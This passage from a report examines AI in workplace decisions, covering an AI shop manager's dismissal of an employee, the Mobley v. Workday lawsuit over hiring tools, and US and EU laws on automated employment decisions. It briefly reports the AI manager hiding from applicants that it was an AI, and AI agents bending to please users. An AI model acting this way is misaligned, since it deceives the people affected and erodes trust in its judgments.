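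The replays also don't show which models judged the case correctly. Luna had named a final warning with an improvement plan as an alternative, and a reasonable manager could have chosen that. To compare the models with people, Andon Labs could give the same file to experienced shop managers and see how many would dismiss the employee. The replays also concern the part of the job that Luna did best, which was weighing a complete file after the staff had found the employee, the rule and the missing warnings.

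### Hiring a replacement

Luna's search for someone to fill the vacancy had more worrying results. Luna favoured hiring one applicant despite several grounds for concern in their record, including frequent job changes. Andon Labs replayed this decision too, again with three runs for each of the seven models.

| What the models knew | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| The application | All 21 recommended hiring |
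| The application and a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 18 wanted to check references first |
| No listed referee could be reached, and the applicant had worked a paid trial shift | 17 recommended hiring |

In the first round, the models interpreted the many jobs as broad experience. That can be true, and frequent moves are common in retail. But the models had no evidence to prefer this reading to the unfavourable one, and a phone call to a former employer could have provided some. Most of them recognised this only after the reminder. Luna's files contained the lesson of the last hire, but, like the handbook, it had no effect until a person brought it up.

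The third row is harder to excuse, because Luna tried to check the references, reached nobody, and still held a trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. A good trial shift is evidence of how someone works, and probably better evidence than an interview. But it is little evidence of whether a person will turn up on time for months, which was the problem with the last employee. Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference before any hiring. Luna couldn't get one, so the applicant wasn't hired.

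The models that shortlisted nearly everyone in the screening experiments had a similar weakness. Yet Luna had rejected the computer science students. This may be because their CVs plainly showed a lack of retail experience, whereas the replacement had that experience and the doubts were open to interpretation. This is a guess, because the replays had only one applicant. Andon Labs could test it by giving the models several applicants, some with good references and some with bad ones, and counting how many of each they would hire.

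### Whether the AI was a lenient boss

Petersson thinks Luna was lenient. "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," he told reporters. Most people who have worked in a shop would probably agree, given 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, but Andon Labs didn't measure what human managers would do.

Luna may have been lenient because it forgot the rule, or because models tend to try to please whoever is talking to them. Better memory would make it stricter in the first case but not in the second. There is some evidence for both. Luna became much stricter once it had the full record, but it approved every request for time off, and its first response to the rediscovered rule was only a warning. Andon Labs' 2025 report had found that its vending agents put pleasing customers first. In Project Vend, the lab's earlier experiment with Anthropic, staff talked an AI shopkeeper into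 selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

Developers can also change an AI's tendency to please people. Anthropic reports that newer models, revised instructions and new tools made its AI-run shop more successful in a second phase. Petersson expects further changes. The Star quotes his warning that models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that letting such models fire employees may lead to a future that humans don't want. In the replays, the stronger models were generally more willing to dismiss workers, which fits his concern. An AI boss's mildness may not last if it comes from faults that its developers are trying to fix.

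One of Luna's remaining employees was relaxed about the dismissal. He had worked part-time at the shop since it opened, and he told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a boss who was "a damn near non-entity". He described his former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to make money, which is sensible because everyone would lose their jobs if the shop closed. The Hustle reports that both employees and Andon Labs call the company's AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb".

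The Star, The Next Web, TechFeed and Pirate Wires don't quote the dismissed employee, who may see things differently. The public record of the misconduct therefore comes from the employer and one colleague, which wouldn't be enough to settle the facts in an ordinary dispute over a dismissal.

### Publicity and the limits of one shop

Barmann writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admits that his own article helps with this. The company does benefit from attention, since it announced in September that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A headline about the first AI to fire a human also attracts much more attention than one about an AI that recommended dismissal after two prompts.

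Luna answered a similar charge in April in *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name. Luna argued that novelty might bring customers in once but couldn't sustain a three-year lease, and pointed to growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a book club. The post is weak evidence, because Luna had instructions to make the shop profitable and good reason to promote it.

Andon Labs published several details that make its headline less impressive, including the prompts, the forgotten handbook, the 11 late arrivals that Luna didn't record, and its agent's attempt to hire someone whose references it couldn't reach. These disclosures suggest that the company was reporting honestly, even if it also wanted publicity. But Andon Labs chose what to publish, and outsiders can't check whether other weeks at the shop went better or worse.

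Secondhand reports add errors. The headline of OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, makes it sound as if the dismissal caused the shop's losses. The shop had few customers and a high rent, so it would probably have lost money even if its workers had had perfect attendance.

The case shows that an AI agent can write a rule and then lose it, and can conceal from applicants that it is an AI without anyone telling it to. One case is too little to show how often such failures happen or whether they would happen with a different memory system, and one dismissal can't show how AI managers treat staff in general. The conditions were also unusual, because the staff worked for a research company that guaranteed their pay and was watching for mistakes. An ordinary shop owner who buys an AI manager to save on wages may not have anyone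 to notice that the handbook is missing, or to ask whether a recommendation to dismiss someone is fair.

### The shop after the dismissal

According to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGate visited Andon Market in September and found no customers, little of use on the shelves and a business losing money fast. The shop was still open in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reported on it. By then, some advocates were warning of an age of "robo-bosses".

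A photograph with KQED's story shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, at least the third model to do the job in eight months. The screen by the telephone also shows $26,247.21, apparently the shop's balance. If that is what remains of the original $100,000, Luna has used up about $74,000. Eight months' rent is $60,000, but it isn't clear whether Luna pays the rent from this account or whether Andon Labs has added money since April.

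## The lawsuit against Workday

Andon Labs built Luna, ran the shop and employed its staff, so there was little doubt that it was responsible for the dismissal. Most employers buy their software from a vendor, and a rejected applicant may not know whether the vendor's model, the employer's settings or a recruiter caused the rejection. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on who is liable for such rejections. More than 11,500 organisations use personnel software from Workday, a Californian company. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in 2023 but did not sue any of the employers that had rejected him.

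No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims may go forward, who may join the case and what evidence the plaintiffs can get.

### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at employers that use Workday's platform and had been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

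Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and can infer race and age from details such as a person's college and year of graduation. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test, and he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on it.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks, because most applications fail. If each application had an independent 5% chance of getting past screening, 100 failures in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time. With a 2% chance, it would happen 13% of the time, and with a 1% chance, 37%. The applications also weren't fully independent, since the same person sent much the same history to all the employers. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person was reading the file at that moment, but it doesn't show that AI made the decision, because an employer can set a simple rule that rejects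 anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence.

Mobley didn't have to rule out such explanations in 2024. When a court decides whether to dismiss a case at the start, it assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible.

### How a software company can be an employer's agent

Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Here "agent" has its legal meaning, a person or company that acts on another's behalf, rather than its meaning in computing. The alleged agent in this case is Workday itself, not its software. A vendor could become an employer's legal agent by supplying a simple scoring formula, but probably not by supplying an LLM agent that only books meeting rooms.

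Lin accepted this theory on 12 July 2024. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing which ones to advance. She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

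In Lin's view, it does not matter whether a person or a program carries out the delegated function. She relied partly on a 1982 appeal ruling about an outside administrator that calculated retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. The administrator was liable because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits to it. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

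At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about an imaginary vendor whose tool, with the vendor's knowledge but not the employers', screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the practice to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

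She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet software isn't the employer's agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the company whose email service delivers the rejections.

Workday had argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. It cited an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not liable under these laws. Lin held that Workday had raised the argument too late and that the argument was wrong in any case. Supervisors are individuals with limited means who work under an employer's close control, and neither is true of Workday as Mobley portrays it.

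After the ruling, employers are still responsible for functions they delegate, so a rejected applicant may have a claim against both the employer and Workday. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his disparate impact claims, which don't require intent, to go forward.

A vendor whose LLM agent searches for, ranks and rejects applicants would find it hard to compare its product to a spreadsheet. But Lin's reasoning doesn't settle whether the developer of a general-purpose model is also an employer's legal agent when the employer rents the model and builds its own recruiting agent on it. The developer supplies the model that judges applicants, though it may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

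### The age collective

Four other people over 40 said they too had applied for hundreds of jobs with almost no success. On 16 May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed them and Mobley to pursue the age claim together with others in the same position. People have to opt into this kind of collective action, whereas an ordinary class action for damages covers everyone who fits its description unless they opt out.

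The collective is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the application automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out which scores count as a recommendation.

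The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, because preliminary certification leads only to a court-approved notice to people who may want to join. Workday objected that the members would differ in qualifications and how often employers had rejected them. Lin answered that the alleged injury is the loss of a fair chance to compete. Even an unqualified applicant can ask a court to end an unfair contest, although her qualifications may affect whether she can claim damages.

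Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The 1.1 billion figure covers every rejection on the platform, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure how many people the AI tools affected. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks. More than 15,000 did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes Workday's latest court filings.

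The age claim could still fail on a legal question unrelated to AI. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law lets employees but not applicants bring disparate impact claims, and it has cited rulings by two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country. Lin rejected the argument again in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July the court refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a later appeal succeeded, the collective would lose its only claim.

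### The tools at issue

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then reports the match as strong, good, fair or low |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits a vacancy |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants for recruiters to consider |
| Workday Assessment Connector | Allegedly learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer of them; Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' AI features |

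Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday acquired. In July 2025, Lin expanded the collective to cover HiredScore's features. According to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, she left the differences between their scoring and that of Candidate Skills Match for a later stage. Workday discusses the first three tools in the table in its latest filings.

None of the four tools, as the court papers describe them, is an LLM agent in Zhao and Wei's sense. Candidate Skills Match resembles the older matching systems in their history, and its authority is limited to recommending. The claims also go back to 2020, before LLMs were common in recruitment. The experiments in which newer LLMs showed little bias over names therefore provide almost no evidence about Workday's tools, and a finding against those tools would be equally weak evidence about LLMs. But the rule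 on vendors' liability would apply to both Workday's tools and LLMs.

### The June 2026 ruling

Mobley's first claim under California law failed in 2024. He accused Workday of helping its customers discriminate, but didn't identify any employer that had discriminated or explain how Workday knew. The plaintiffs later accused Workday of discriminating through its own conduct, and on 22 June 2026 Lin let that claim proceed.

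Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that a particular employer broke the law, which matters a great deal in a case involving hundreds of employers. Workday also objected that California law shouldn't apply to applicants who live and seek jobs in other states. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

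She also allowed a disability claim by one of the plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. Hughes alleges that screening tools can take medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. The plaintiffs in the Meta case make a similar argument about leave.

Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about how Workday selects its own staff. Both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make to their complaint, so she didn't decide whether either had merit.

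### Evidence that the plaintiffs lack

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the tools scored older and younger applicants. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday doesn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts give the customers all rights to that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A plaintiff can sue the vendor without suing an employer, but may still have to ask each employer for the evidence.

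The plaintiffs' lawyers received a list of Workday's customers on 7 October 2025, but by mid-January 2026 they had sent no formal demands for evidence to any outside company, as Lin noted in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). She wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Gaps in the plaintiffs' case may therefore come from the contracts, the lawyers' delay, or an absence of discrimination.

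Beeler also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their work. Companies might run fewer tests if they had to hand over every unfavourable one, but this rule leaves outsiders unable to check Workday's public statement that it tests its products rigorously.

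According to PYMNTS's summary of an article by three lawyers, Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. This may be consistent with the other accounts, because an audit can use records of past applications, while the privileged tests used data that lawyers had selected.

### Workday's defence

In September 2026, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs also wanted to bring a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. If she agrees, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, which few are likely to do over a single job application. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

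Bot Mutiny summarises Workday's position in the filings as that of "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Each customer chooses whether to switch on a feature and how to configure it, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. A recruiter at one company may follow the match score closely while a recruiter at another ignores it. On this view, a court would have to examine each vacancy separately to determine whether the employer had delegated anything to Workday.

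The company adds that there was no common policy, because two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. It also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of the tools scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

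Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It is hard to attribute those results to the AI if applicants fare just as badly where it is switched off.

This is a serious argument, and the lack of evidence on age may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem, but the comparison is crude. Employers everywhere reject most applications, so two groups of employers can both produce long lists of rejections even if one group rejects older people more often. A proper comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with and without the feature.

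The same figures suggest that many members did encounter the tools. About 18% of these employers had enabled one, so if someone applied to ten of them at random, the chance that at least one had enabled a tool would be about 86%. But this is only a probability, and each member has to show that a tool actually scored her.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That may be true of the software's inputs, but it doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, because a qualification can be closely related to age. For example, a tool that rewards recently fashionable skills may favour younger people without using dates of birth.

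### A right to see the score

Mobley's case requires statistics about groups, while *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which applicants filed in California in January 2026, concerns what a vendor owes each person it scores. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold, a recruiting-software company, profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law.

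The main federal law of this kind is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, best known for its rules on credit files. It also covers reports that outside companies supply to employers, such as background checks. The subject of a report can ask to see the information and dispute mistakes. An employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a report must first give her a copy.

Suppose the hospital's software gives a payroll applicant 2 out of 5 because it missed her certificate. To win a disparate impact claim, she would have to show that the tool disadvantages a group she belongs to, and the error might have nothing to do with her group. If the score counted as a consumer report, she could see the mistake and ask for a correction before the rejection became final. But an accurate report would give her little to dispute, even if the score rested on a criterion that unfairly excluded older people.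 Applicants could therefore need both kinds of protection.

The legal question is whether a match score resembles a background check. A vendor can argue that it only helps an employer read applications that people sent to that employer. The vendor more closely resembles a reporting agency if it adds information from other sources or builds a profile that it uses for several employers.

### How four companies can cause one disparity

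*Mobley* treats the vendor as a single company, but a hiring system often combines parts from several vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a program that extracts information from CVs may seem unbiased by itself but contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cutoff.

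Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal ability and equal total experience apply for payroll jobs at the hospital. More of the women have taken a career break. The companies and numbers are invented.

| Company | What it contributes | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Records of past payroll staff, few of whom had taken a break | The scores that result |
| Model developer | A model that learned to reward long experience | The hospital's applicants |
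| Vendor | A CV reader that counts only the years since the last break, and labels for scores ("fair" from 60, "good" from 70) | The applicants' gender |
| Hospital | A rule that only "good" applicants advance | How the software calculates a score |

The CV reader undercounts women's experience more often than men's, and the model gives applicants lower scores for the missing years. A test that only swapped the names would not detect this, because the reader treats a man and a woman with the same career in the same way. The men average 72 points and the women 69, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 60 men and 45 women reach 70, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If the hospital also advanced "fair" applicants, about 93 men and 87 women would pass, a ratio of 0.94.

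The gap would disappear if the CV reader counted all the years or if the model gave no credit for extra ones. It would nearly disappear with the hospital's lower cutoff. Each company can therefore truthfully say that the gap would have been much smaller if another company had acted differently. There is no obvious way to assign each company a percentage of the blame, because the three choices together produce the gap.

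The vendor has the scores but can't compare men with women. The hospital may know the gender of applicants who volunteered it, but one vacancy may attract too few applicants for a reliable comparison, and the hospital couldn't trace a gap to the CV reader. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the parties cooperated, none could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too pessimistic. If the companies gave one auditor access, the auditor could send test applications through the complete system and change one part at a time, as researchers do with LLMs. The paper reviews literature and regulations without testing a real system, so it shows why such an audit is hard to arrange but not that it would fail.

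### Records that would show who decided

Many of the disputes in *Mobley* are about simple facts of what happened to an application. A log, a dated record that the software makes automatically, could settle several of them.

| What an investigator needs to know | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Whether AI took part | Which features were on for this vacancy, and who had switched them on |
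| What the software read | The information it extracted, stored with the original CV |
| What it concluded | The score and label, with the versions of the CV reader and the model |
| Who set the standard | The criteria and cutoff, with the name of the person who set them and the date |
| Whether a person reviewed the file | Whether a recruiter opened it before the rejection, and what recommendation was on the screen |
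| What caused the rejection | The person or rule that triggered it, and the time |

The last line of the log might be enough to identify the cause of Mobley's 1:50 a.m. rejection. If the employer had set a fixed rule about a required qualification, the rejection would trace back to the employer, and Workday's role would be like the spreadsheet maker's. If a low match score had triggered the rejection, responsibility would lie with the tool and whoever let its score determine the outcome. The log might instead show that a recruiter working late had rejected him.

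Some of these records already exist. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Contracts could state who keeps such records, for how long, and who must produce them in a dispute. The claims in *Mobley* go back to September 2020, so a company that deleted its records after two years would have none for the earliest claims.

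Finding a disparity between groups requires records of many applications and data on the applicants' age, gender or race, preferably stored apart from the files that recruiters see. To find the cause, an investigator must rerun the same applications with one part changed, so the companies must have kept old versions of the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that CV readers, models and cutoffs keep changing, so an audit of this year's system may not describe the one that rejected someone last year. These archives would also hold a lot of personal information, which vendors can fail to protect, as the McHire exposure showed.

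An LLM agent needs a longer record because it chooses its own steps. The log would have to include its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the result of each tool call and the model in use at the time. The agent's explanation of its decision cannot replace this record. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should keep the log, because the agent's notes may be as incomplete as Luna's.

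## Laws on automated employment decisions

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* rely on discrimination statutes that don't mention AI. Newer laws specifically cover automated decisions. Some require a human decision-maker, some require bias tests, and others require employers to manage risks, tell people about the system and hear their appeals. Several of the strictest had not taken effect as of December 2026.

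### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's legislature tried twice to stop employers from leaving dismissals to software. The first bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline workers, dismiss them or deactivate their accounts (Fisher Phillips, *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025), objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied even to simple scheduling software (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*).

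The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. According to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), early versions covered deactivations, entitled workers to a copy of 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages. The final law covers only employees, entitles them only to a description of the data, and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

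Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate the decision, and if they cannot, the employer may not use the output. When the employer does use the output, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact. Andon Labs' staff would probably have met this standard, because they reviewed the case against their shop's employee and chose dismissal themselves.

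The law doesn't define "primarily". But once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden matters because the employer holds the records. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for punitive damages.

Corroboration may be a weak safeguard because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. In the earlier payroll example, a reviewer who checked Mara's mistaken low rating against her manager's reviews would have confirmed it. The law also doesn't apply to hiring, so it doesn't stop employers from letting software reject applicants.

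### European rules on human decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers both hiring and dismissal. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

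The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is rarely a safe basis in recruitment, because an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

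The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter but covers only digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign food deliveries through an app. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, even if the worker consents to an automated one. Workers can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must answer within two weeks.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What a human must do | Status in December 2026 |
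|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Take part in the decision | Vetoed |
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Take part, and corroborate the output if the employer relies primarily on it | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Take part, unless an exception applies | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Take the decision | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |

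### When a score counts as the decision

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

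The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have had no way to demand an explanation of her score, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have been required to explain it. The American judge in Workday's case used a similar argument about a gap in liability.

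The same reasoning plausibly covers a vendor that scores job applicants. If a hospital rejects nearly everyone the vendor scores low, the vendor has made an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions. The court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the hospital relied strongly on the score, since a recruiter may agree with it after reading the file. Hiding recommendations on a random tenth of files would provide better evidence.

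In February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. Handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

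### How New York City tests for bias

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't require a human to make the decision. The city began to enforce it in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

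Screening counts as an employment decision under the law, even if a person makes the final choice. Searching a CV database and inviting people to apply don't count, because those people haven't applied for a specific job. An agent that decides whom to approach could therefore favour one group without triggering an audit. The employer is responsible for the audit, even if the vendor arranges it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

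impact ratio = group's rate / highest rate of any group

For a tool that selects people, the rate is the selection rate. For a tool that scores them, it is the share of the group scoring above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares these rates across sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. This invented example shows why the combinations matter.

| Applicants selected | Men | Women | Total |
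|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The ratio between men and women is 1.0, and so is the ratio between groups A and B. But men in group B and women in group A each have a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, which the totals don't show.

Using the median in an audit can also understate a gap. In the earlier example of scores from four companies' software, men averaged 72 points and women 69, with a standard deviation of 8. With equal numbers of both, about 57% of men and 43% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.74. An employer that interviewed only applicants with at least 85 points would select about 5.2% of the men and 2.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.44. The audit would report 0.74 whichever cutoff the employer used.

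The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to change or abandon a tool after a bad result. The pressure on employers comes from publicity and from applicants, who could use the published figures in claims under other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it wouldn't have to examine the age bias that the *Mobley* plaintiffs allege.

### How employers can decide that they are not covered

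In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement ineffective. The department had relied on complaints and received very few. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about automated employment decision tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

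The law's definition excludes some tools that strongly influence decisions, and better enforcement would not change that. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If a score counts for 40% of a decision, experience for 35% and an interview for 25%, the employer needs an audit. If experience instead counts for 40% and the interview for 20%, the employer doesn't need one, even though the score still counts for 40%.

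Each employer makes this assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports finding 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers' websites. An employer without a published audit may be ignoring the rules, but it may also have no such tool or have one that falls outside the definition, and an applicant can't tell which.

The definition also lets employers avoid publishing poor results. An employer whose private test gives a ratio of 0.6 can instruct its recruiters to give the score no more weight than experience, and it has more reason to do so than an employer with a ratio of 0.95. The published audits therefore probably make the tools in use look better than they are.

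### Risk management under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act largely avoids this problem because it classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, not by how much weight a recruiter gives them. Its high-risk list includes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, assigns tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, monitors performance, or informs decisions on promotion and dismissal. Systems that perform narrow tasks, such as sorting files, are exempt unless they profile people.

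The vendor of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, document how the system works, and build in automatic logging and the means for human oversight. The design must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, though in experiments awareness alone was not enough to counter it. Employers must monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use.

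Under EU law, an employer that rents a general-purpose model and turns it into a recruiting agent may take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. This rule partly answers a question that the *Mobley* rulings leave open. Employers must also keep the logs for at least six months, which would be too short for a dispute like *Mobley*.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, the EU's legislators postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

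Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions from workers' faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The amendment also weakened employers' duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and they now only have to support that understanding. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, the European Trade Union Confederation objected that the Act contained few references to the workplace to begin with.

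### Notice and appeal in four American states

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the new rules in California and Colorado. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) covers Illinois and Connecticut.

| State | Duties start | What triggers them | Before the decision | After an unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Use of AI in a covered employment decision | Notice | Nothing specific to AI |
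| California (privacy rules) | 1 January 2027 | The system decides without human involvement | Detailed notice | Information on request, and an appeal to a human if there was no opt-out, with exceptions |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | The output materially influences the decision | Short notice, possibly a public posting | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
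| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | The output is a substantial factor | Written notice of the tool, its purpose and its data | Nothing specific to AI |

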